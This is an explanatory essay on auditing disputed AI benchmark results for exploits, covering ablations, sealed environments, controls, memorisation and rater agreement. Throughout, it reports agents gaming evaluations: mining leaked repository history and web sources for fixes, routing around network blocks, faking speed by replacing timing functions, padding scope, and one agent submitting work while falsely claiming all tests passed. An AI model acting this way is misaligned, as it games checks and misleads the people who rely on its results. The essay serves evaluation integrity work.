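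The choice of agent matters as much as the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, the judges confirmed violations by GPT-5.6 Sol on 71 of 104 tasks and by GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. A series of clean runs by Astra would be weak evidence that an answer was out of reach, because Astra may never have looked for it. A reviewer should include an agent known to search for answers, preferably the one that produced the disputed result.

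### Repairs that the harness never uses

A repair can also fail because it changes something that doesn't affect the run, such as the unused configuration field in the other SWE-bench Pro task. The same task had a less obvious version of this problem. Its configuration named a ready-made image, and the harness started every run from that image instead of building a new one. The automatic repair added a clean-up step to the build instructions, but this would have had no effect while the configuration still named the old image, so the repair also had to delete the line naming it. A person separately repaired the task by pointing the configuration to an image with a clean history, without changing the build instructions. Both repairs worked, and fresh runs after each produced legitimate passes.

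A reviewer could make the opposite mistake on SWE-PolyBench, another benchmark of real bugs. According to Poolside, the benchmark's published images no longer contain the leaked history, but the code that builds them hasn't been corrected. Rebuilding the images to make the test more independent would bring the leak back.

A reviewer can't find either problem by inspecting the files they edited. They have to start a run in the usual way, open the environment the agent will receive, and try to reach the answer from there.

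### What Poolside found after the first fix

In May 2026, Poolside described an exploit that turned out to be the first of several. The company was training its Laguna M.1 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% (apparently percentage points) to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly, so the developers suspected an exploit.

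The developers soon found that the task images contained the repositories' later history, and that the model was searching it for the fix. They could have stopped after removing that history, but they kept reading runs and found agents trying to get the project from GitHub.

Blocking GitHub was awkward because the harness needed it to install software during setup and scoring, and because it had legitimate uses, such as reading the source code of a library that the project depended on. The block was effective on the SWE-bench family, but agents then turned to package registries, web archives and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. One tried to download a published release of Astropy, an astronomy library, to read the function it was supposed to repair.

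That download failed, as did the attempt to copy Django from GitHub, and Poolside acknowledges that agents did not always find what they were looking for. The later layers therefore show where agents searched, but not how many points each source added. Poolside does not report a score for the training run after each fix, so the share of the 20-point rise that came from the repository history is unknown.

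The investigation also found incomplete clean-ups. SWE-bench Multilingual removes a repository's other branches but leaves its tags, which are named pointers to particular commits and may lead to the fix. A reviewer who listed only the branches would miss the remaining tags.

Poolside concluded that no change to a benchmark can prevent every form of cheating while the agent has access to the web. Some tasks need that access, including one that requires the agent to download a video. Poolside added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history, which made cheating less common but did not stop it. It is also building language-model judges, but these can detect only the exploits Poolside already knows about. It therefore continues to review samples of its runs and has begun to log the agents' network requests.

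A reviewer of a single result can do the same on a smaller scale by reading the new runs in full after each fix, including the failures. A failed lookup shows that the agent is still searching and indicates where it might succeed next time.

### New tests with the old flaw

Testing a submission on new inputs reveals hardcoded answers but not flaws in the scoring program. Zhong and colleagues point out that every KernelBench task in their set uses the same scoring program, so a submission that replaces the timing function can appear infinitely fast on all of them. If a reviewer tried such a submission on ten new matrices, it would pass all ten tests.

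New data can also contain the same clue. If a reviewer generated another thousand datasets for the causal-discovery task with the original program, causes would still come before their effects, and the shortcut would work as well as before.

Moving the submission to a more secure environment has similar limits. Zheng and colleagues worked out which exploits in their corpus each of six common protections would have prevented on its own. Running the grader in a separate environment was the most effective. For four kinds of weakness, including readable answers and writable grading files, it would have prevented the exploits in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. Blocking the network would have prevented only about 2%, because most of these exploits used local files. That protection matters far more on SWE-bench Pro, where agents often took fixes from the web.

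None of the six protections removed exploits that relied on the grader accepting a crash or timeout as a pass, or on criteria too weak to describe the task. These flaws lie in how the grader interprets a result, so they remain wherever the grader runs. The submission itself can also contain an exploit. Some graders load the agent's output with a Python function that can execute code stored in the file, which lets the submission run commands during scoring.

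To find such flaws, the reviewer should give the new tests some submissions that must fail, such as an empty file, a program that crashes immediately and one that returns a wrong answer. If any of these passes, good results on the new tests don't clear the original submission. The reviewer should also measure the result in a way that shares as little as possible with the original harness.

### Answers stored in the model

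Sealing the environment can't remove answers a model has memorised. OpenAI noticed signs of such memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that the company had considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and suggested that Django had added it in version 4.1 (the correct version) or 4.2.

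OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out what the model had memorized, and could change its approach after each answer. All three reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier, and its answer included the line numbers of the change.

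GPT-5 had the correct fixes, so its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. The results are good evidence that the models had seen these tasks, but weaker evidence about any particular score, because a model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may still have worked it out during the run.

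Memory and web lookup can both supply the same fix. Suppose a model has memorized a fix but copies it from the web because that is easier. When a reviewer blocks web access, the model writes the same fix from memory and the score doesn't change.

A reviewer can look for details in the submission that neither the task nor the repository supplies, as with "edit_only". The reviewer can also change the task so that the published fix is wrong, for example by requiring a different parameter name and stating it in the description. A model that reproduces the old fix will then fail. A model that has memorised the idea behind the fix can still adapt it, so passing the altered task doesn't rule out memorisation.

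Newly written private tasks offer better protection, but they test the model's general ability and can't show how it produced the disputed submission. Switching to a less contaminated benchmark has the same drawback. When OpenAI used the same questioning on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### A test that could not have caught the exploit

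Some results come out clean only because the test would have cleared any result. The order-matching task includes an exploit called scope padding, in which the agent adds orders that aren't part of the assignment. In the scripted examples, only two of the four required orders are finished, which should give a score of 0.50. Adding and completing two easy orders from another batch raises the score to four out of six, or 0.67.

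If a reviewer tests this run by restoring any missing orders and clearing any false completion marks, the score stays at 0.67, because the run used neither exploit. The score falls to 0.50 only when the reviewer removes the extra orders. Trying the first test on a planted example of padding would have shown that the test doesn't detect it.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* found the same weakness in a language-model monitor. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught all ten scripted examples of the two exploits described in its instructions and raised no false alarms on ten honest runs. But it flagged none of 25 runs with scope padding, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. It usually described the extra orders correctly but did not treat them as a way of raising the score.

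A positive control that copies the suspected exploit shows only that the test can detect that exploit. To make a broader claim, a reviewer needs to plant other kinds of exploits as well, ideally chosen by someone who didn't design the test.

The reviewer should also find out why a control succeeded. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 padded runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but all its explanations included the false claim that the agent had removed required orders. When given more detailed evidence about each run, it still flagged all the padded runs, but also 15 of the 25 honest ones. An ablation can also succeed by accident. For example, if the edit slows down every program, it can appear to have disabled the planted cache.

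### What a clean result entitles a reviewer to say

A clean result covers only the exploits the reviewer removed, under the conditions tested. Suppose the invented routine still takes 10 ms on new inputs after the reviewer deletes its memory cache and its saved file. Suppose also that the same edits slow a control copy, which has only those two exploits, from 10 ms to 100 ms. The reviewer can then say that the two exploits, alone or together, don't account for the routine's speed in this harness, but the routine may still contain others.

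For a fresh run, the statement should also include the agent, the level of network access and the number of attempts. If none of eight independent attempts reached the answer, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 attempts with no successes. Luo and colleagues say the results on their three repaired tasks don't guarantee that the information is unreachable in general.

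Zheng and colleagues build such limits into their verdicts. Their system's "Checked" label means that a run stayed within the boundaries the system monitors, not that the work achieves the task's purpose. When they replayed 60 known exploits, the system labelled none of them "Checked". It correctly identified 50 as violations, mislabelled 2 as runs that had left an available exploit unused, and labelled the other 8 "Inconclusive", the verdict for missing or contradictory evidence. A reviewer also needs an inconclusive verdict, because an unchanged score is not evidence in the submission's favour if the positive control fails or the logs don't show that the edit took effect.

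## How an ablation can wrongly convict a result

An ablation can lower a submission's score even if the suspected exploit did nothing. The reviewer's edit may disable code that the honest work depends on, or the repaired environment may lack something the agent needs, and the drop then looks like the result of removing the exploit. An honest submission can also lose its score even when every measurement is sound, because nobody decided what the task permitted or because two reviewers interpreted the same run differently.

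### Clearing the workspace along with the answers

Fast programs for graphics processors commonly set up their working memory once and reuse it on every call. The legitimate version of Twinkle's eigensolver, which had no stored answers, opened its connection to NVIDIA's solver library once and kept the library's blocks of working memory, indexed by the number and size of the matrices.

The cached entry indexed its stored answers by the numbers in the matrices, so when the same numbers came up again, it could return a stored answer instead of computing the decomposition. A workspace holds intermediate values that the next call overwrites, so a new matrix of the same size still needs a full decomposition.

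A reviewer who starts a new process for every timed call, with no warm-up, clears both. Suppose rebuilding the workspace takes 0.5 ms. That hardly matters for a set of matrices that takes 107 ms, but it raises the time for the smallest set nearly sixfold, from 0.103 ms to 0.603 ms. Because the competition's score is a geometric mean, the honest solver's overall time would rise by about 17%, none of it because of stored answers. Nearly nine-tenths of that increase would come from the smallest set.

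If the ablation also removes the workspace, rebuilding it adds roughly the same number of milliseconds to every set, whereas removing stored answers adds the most time to the sets that need the most computation. A control that reuses its workspace but stores no answers will slow down too. An untimed call on a different matrix of the same size, made before the timed one, fixes this by rebuilding the workspace without storing the answer to the timed matrix.

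If the reviewer can't tell what a block of retained memory holds, they can overwrite it with random numbers between calls. A program that uses the block as a workspace will still return the right answer at the same speed, while one that stores answers there will return a wrong one. But a program that keeps legitimate constants there, such as a table of sines, will also return a wrong answer, so the reviewer should read the code before concluding that the program cheated.

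### Files and packages that a repaired environment leaves out

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the scoring programs of Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate sandbox, where agents couldn't tamper with them. Only the files on a list crossed from the agent's workspace into the sandbox. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. A model repairing the task added a check against programs that looked up the answer by file name and shortened the list of files.

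All 11 honest solutions that the researchers had stored still passed. Then a model solved the task from scratch and put part of its program in a file that wasn't on the list, so the program failed in the sandbox because the file was missing. The repairing model read the error, added the file to the list and kept the new check. The stored solutions and another new one then all passed.

Across 102 tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5 passed 93.1% of its honest attempts before any repairs. It passed 91.2% after repairs that had survived a review, a replay of the stored solutions and a fresh attempt, but only 71.2% when the researchers accepted repairs without these checks. Skipping only the replays lowered the rate from 91.2% to 87.6%. Skipping only the fresh attempts made no measurable difference, so cases like the image classifier, which a fresh attempt can catch, may be rare.

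Testing a new check against stored solutions protects honest work only if those solutions are varied. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, the developers attacked their own scoring programs and tested each new check against both the attack that prompted it and the reference solutions. That is a sensible minimum, but it would miss a check that blocks an approach the reference solutions never use, which is how the repaired KernelBench verifier came to reject every honest program.

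Blocking network access causes similar failures. If an agent needs to install a library or download a compiler, the transcript will contain a failed installation shortly before the agent changes its approach or gives up. Deleting a repository's history can also break an installation, because some projects get their version number from Git tags when they build.

The reviewer can avoid most of this by installing the packages before sealing the environment, in versions that predate the known fix. Jain's list of permitted package registries serves the same purpose with less preparation but less protection. Sorting the blocked requests by purpose also helps. If an agent made forty requests for libraries and none for the answer, its lower score is poor evidence that it depended on the answer.

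### One pass in nine attempts

Even when nothing breaks, the sealed task may be much harder than the one the agent originally attempted. Luo and colleagues describe such a case from Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark they audited. The agent receives 3D shape files for the parts of an industrial robot arm. It has to write a description of the arm that lists every part and gives each joint's position and how it moves.

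Three models had passed by finding an existing description online. They had found it in different repositories, and blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off all outside access. Each model then made three more attempts. None of the nine attempts reached the published description, and one passed.

Anthropic's Fable 5 produced the pass. The model tried to install a library for reading shape files, but the installation failed without a network connection. It then wrote its own reader, fitted circles and cylinders to the parts to locate the joints, and checked each joint against features it hadn't used in the fitting. Its description matched the hidden reference on all 11 joints, and two language-model judges classified the pass as legitimate.

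Luo and colleagues could easily have seen no passes. If each attempt had a one-in-nine chance of success, all nine would fail about 35% of the time. After nine failures, the true success rate could still have been as high as 28%, at 95% confidence, even with the three models' attempts pooled.

A model could also fail here for reasons other than being unable to do the work. None of the nine attempts had network access to install the missing library. The pass mark was also strict. One model that never passed scored between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1 on the task's own evaluator in its three attempts. In its best attempt it described all 12 parts correctly, but its reward was still zero. The pass rate alone would not distinguish that model from one that submitted an empty file.

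So nine failures would not have shown that the task was impossible. Nor would they have made the earlier descriptions worthless, since those had satisfied the evaluator and someone who needed a model of the arm could have used them. Because the transcripts contain lookups, the earlier passes don't support the claim that the agents could work out a robot's joints from its shape. Nine failures in a sealed environment would have added little to that evidence.

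When a repair blocks the exploit but no legitimate pass follows, Luo and colleagues report the task as sealed but not yet validated for reuse. A report on a single disputed result can likewise say that the claimed score is no longer supported and that the agent's legitimate score is unknown.

### Rescue tests

In a *rescue test*, the reviewer keeps the exploit blocked, restores what the honest work may have needed by means the task permits, and scores the result again. If the score recovers, removing the exploit had also disrupted the honest work. For the robot arm, the reviewer would install the missing library, keep the network closed and give the three models more attempts.

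In the invented routine, the overly broad edit switched off all storage and raised the time from the claimed 10 ms to 80 ms. Restoring only the partial results within each call brings the time down to 50 ms. Of the 70 ms increase, 40 ms therefore came from losing the cache and 30 ms from damage to permitted code. Reporting 80 ms would have understated the residual gain as 20 ms instead of 50 ms.

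A submission that crashes after the edit has no score to rescue until the reviewer gives it an honest fallback.

Restoring a component can also bring the exploit back, so the reviewer should repeat the positive control with that component in place. The reviewer should also restore it in the negative control. If an honest program that the ablation never harmed also speeds up, the reviewer has added an improvement instead of undoing damage.

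A fix that lets honest solutions pass again needs protection from later changes. In the eleventh round of Zhong and colleagues' repair of KernelBench, the model fixing the verifier tested it on a typical honest program. The program failed because one defence had switched off a Python module that such programs need in order to load. After the model narrowed the defence, most of Gemini's honest solutions passed, whereas none had passed in the eighth round. In the next two rounds, the model copied the broad version of the defence back from other tasks, and the honest pass rate returned to zero. The loop would have rejected those copies if the typical program had become a permanent negative control.

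The submitter may be able to rescue the result better than the reviewer can, because they know why each part of the code is there. Before publishing, the reviewer should send them the diff, the logs and the controls, and allow time for a reply. The submitter might identify a legitimate component that the edit disabled, or supply a version that doesn't use the exploit.

Repairs need limits, or the submitter could use the extra time to improve unrelated code. The reviewer can ask the submitter to change only the disputed part, then check the new diff. The repaired version is a different submission, so its score should appear next to the ablated score.

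### A cache that the contract might allow

According to Twinkle, whether the cached eigensolver was cheating depends on the contract. The competition required a solver that kept no answers between calls, so the entry broke its terms. In a service whose clients keep asking about the same matrix, returning a stored answer is good engineering, and 1.203 ms would be a valid measure of how fast the service answers a repeated request.

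The invented routine shows how much the contract can matter. With its cache, the submission takes 10 ms on a repeated input and 60 ms on a new one. If *h* is the share of requests that are repeats, its average time is

10*h* + 60(1 − *h*) = 60 − 50*h* milliseconds

Without the cache, the code takes 50 ms on every request. The cache therefore helps once more than 20% of requests are repeats. When 80% are repeats, the average is 20 ms, and a reviewer who insisted on the ablated 50 ms would tell the service's owner that the code takes two and a half times as long as it will in use.

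A cache can be unsafe even when the contract allows caching. The eigensolver entry's partial fingerprint was safe only because the competition repeated its inputs. A real service would need a more reliable way to recognise a repeated matrix.

If neither the task's wording nor the person who set it settles the question, the reviewer can publish separate times for new and repeated inputs, each labelled with the use it describes, as Twinkle suggests for competitions that permit stored results. A rule written after the dispute should apply only to later submissions, because applying it to the disputed one would penalise a choice the submitter had no reason to avoid.

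Unclear contracts also affect work that involves no exploit. In Luo and colleagues' audit, one agent wrote all seven required tests, and they ran successfully, but it put them in a new file when the grading rubric required an existing one. The researchers classed the pass as unearned but treated the case as a mismatch between the task and its grader, not as reward hacking.

In another task, the description specified one behaviour and an existing test required the opposite. The agent followed the description and disclosed that the test still failed. One language-model judge labelled the pass "unearned" and another labelled it "legitimate". The final label was "unearned", although a reader could reasonably prefer an agent that follows the description and discloses the conflict.

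### Why 87% agreement can give a kappa of 0.25

People disagree about such cases too. To check their judging process, two members of Luo's team independently labelled the same 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34 of them (87.2%), but *Cohen's kappa*, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, was only 0.25 because it corrects for agreement expected by chance.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula:

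κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement. *P*ₑ is the share expected if each person gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as their actual verdicts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The published figures are enough to reconstruct the individual verdicts. One author was harsher in every disagreement, so only two tables of verdicts give a kappa of 0.25. Either the authors agreed that 33 runs were legitimate and 1 was unearned, or they agreed that 33 were unearned and 1 was legitimate. When they divided the unearned passes into reward hacking and other kinds, their agreement fell from 34 runs to 31. They must therefore have agreed that at least three runs were unearned while disagreeing about the kind, so the table with 33 unearned runs is the correct one.

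| | Lenient author: legitimate | Lenient author: unearned |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh author: legitimate | 1 | 0 |
| Harsh author: unearned | 5 | 33 |

The harsh author called 38 of the 39 runs unearned and the lenient author called 33 unearned. Random verdicts in those proportions would agree on

(38 × 33 + 1 × 6) ÷ 39² = 82.8%

of runs. Kappa is therefore (0.8718 − 0.8284) ÷ (1 − 0.8284), or 0.25. The authors agreed often, but mostly because both found nearly everything in the sample unearned.

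A low kappa can come from a lopsided sample as well as from careless reviewers. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows this with two examiners who agree on 53 of 60 eyes. When they both say "yes" for 52 of those eyes and "no" for 1, kappa is 0.18. When the 53 agreements split 27 to 26, kappa is 0.77.

Some researchers adjust for this with *PABAK*, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, which for two categories is 2*P*ₒ − 1. Luo and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.74. But PABAK assumes that neither rater is harsher than the other, and one of the raters here was harsher. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how reliably people rate city streets from photographs, recommends reporting PABAK alongside kappa because the two measure different things.

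The table is more useful to an accused submitter than either number. Six of the runs were judged legitimate by at least one author, and the authors agreed on just one of those six. The 87.2% mostly reflects agreement about bad runs, so it is almost no evidence that two reviewers would recognise the same honest run.

The same weakness affects the test of the automatic judges. They matched the authors' labels on all 31 runs where the authors agreed with each other, but only one of those runs was legitimate. This is good evidence that the judges recognise a clear hack, but one legitimate run is too few to establish how often they wrongly flag legitimate work.

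Agreement between judges is more informative when the sample is balanced. In *BAITBENCH*, two language-model judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.872. Both called 681 runs reward hacking, a little over half, so chance alone would have produced much less agreement. Model judges can still differ in severity. In *Incident-Arena*, Astra labelled many more trials suspicious or exploitative than another judge did.

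Two people should judge a disputed result separately, after agreeing on what happens if their verdicts differ. They should first practise on a set with roughly equal numbers of known exploits and known honest solutions, and publish the full table of results. If one reviewer is consistently harsher, they should write down the rule each has been using and choose between the rules, because averaging the verdicts would leave the outcome dependent on who reviewed it.

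### The score and the agent's intent

An ablation is evidence about whether a result's score supports the claim, but not about whether the agent, or the person who submitted its work, knowingly used a forbidden method.

Luo and colleagues label violations separately from unearned passes. They call a pass a violation only if there is a specific mechanism for bypassing the evaluation, evidence that the agent knowingly chose it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and relevance to the grade. A pass that doesn't meet all three conditions can still be unearned. They have a separate category for deliberate attempts that didn't produce the pass.

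The evidence of intent usually comes from the transcript. In one SWE-bench Pro run, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 saw a test fail and worked out that its own change had caused the failure. It then noticed that the tests passed if Python loaded an older installed copy of the program instead of the modified code, and it submitted the work, claiming that all tests passed. A re-run could show that the modified code fails the test, but only the transcript shows that the agent knew this.

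A drop in score on new inputs also doesn't show whether the model meant to cheat. In *EvilGenie* (2025), the held-out tests wrongly flagged some legitimate attempts that had failed to generalise.

The reviewer should therefore write "the speedup falls from tenfold to twofold without the cache" and leave out "cheated" unless there is separate evidence for it. The distinction also applies when people are open about what they did. Twinkle described the eigensolver's cache in full and didn't claim the 1.203 ms as a numerical advance. That openness counts in favour of the people involved, but it doesn't make the time valid for a competition in stateless solvers.
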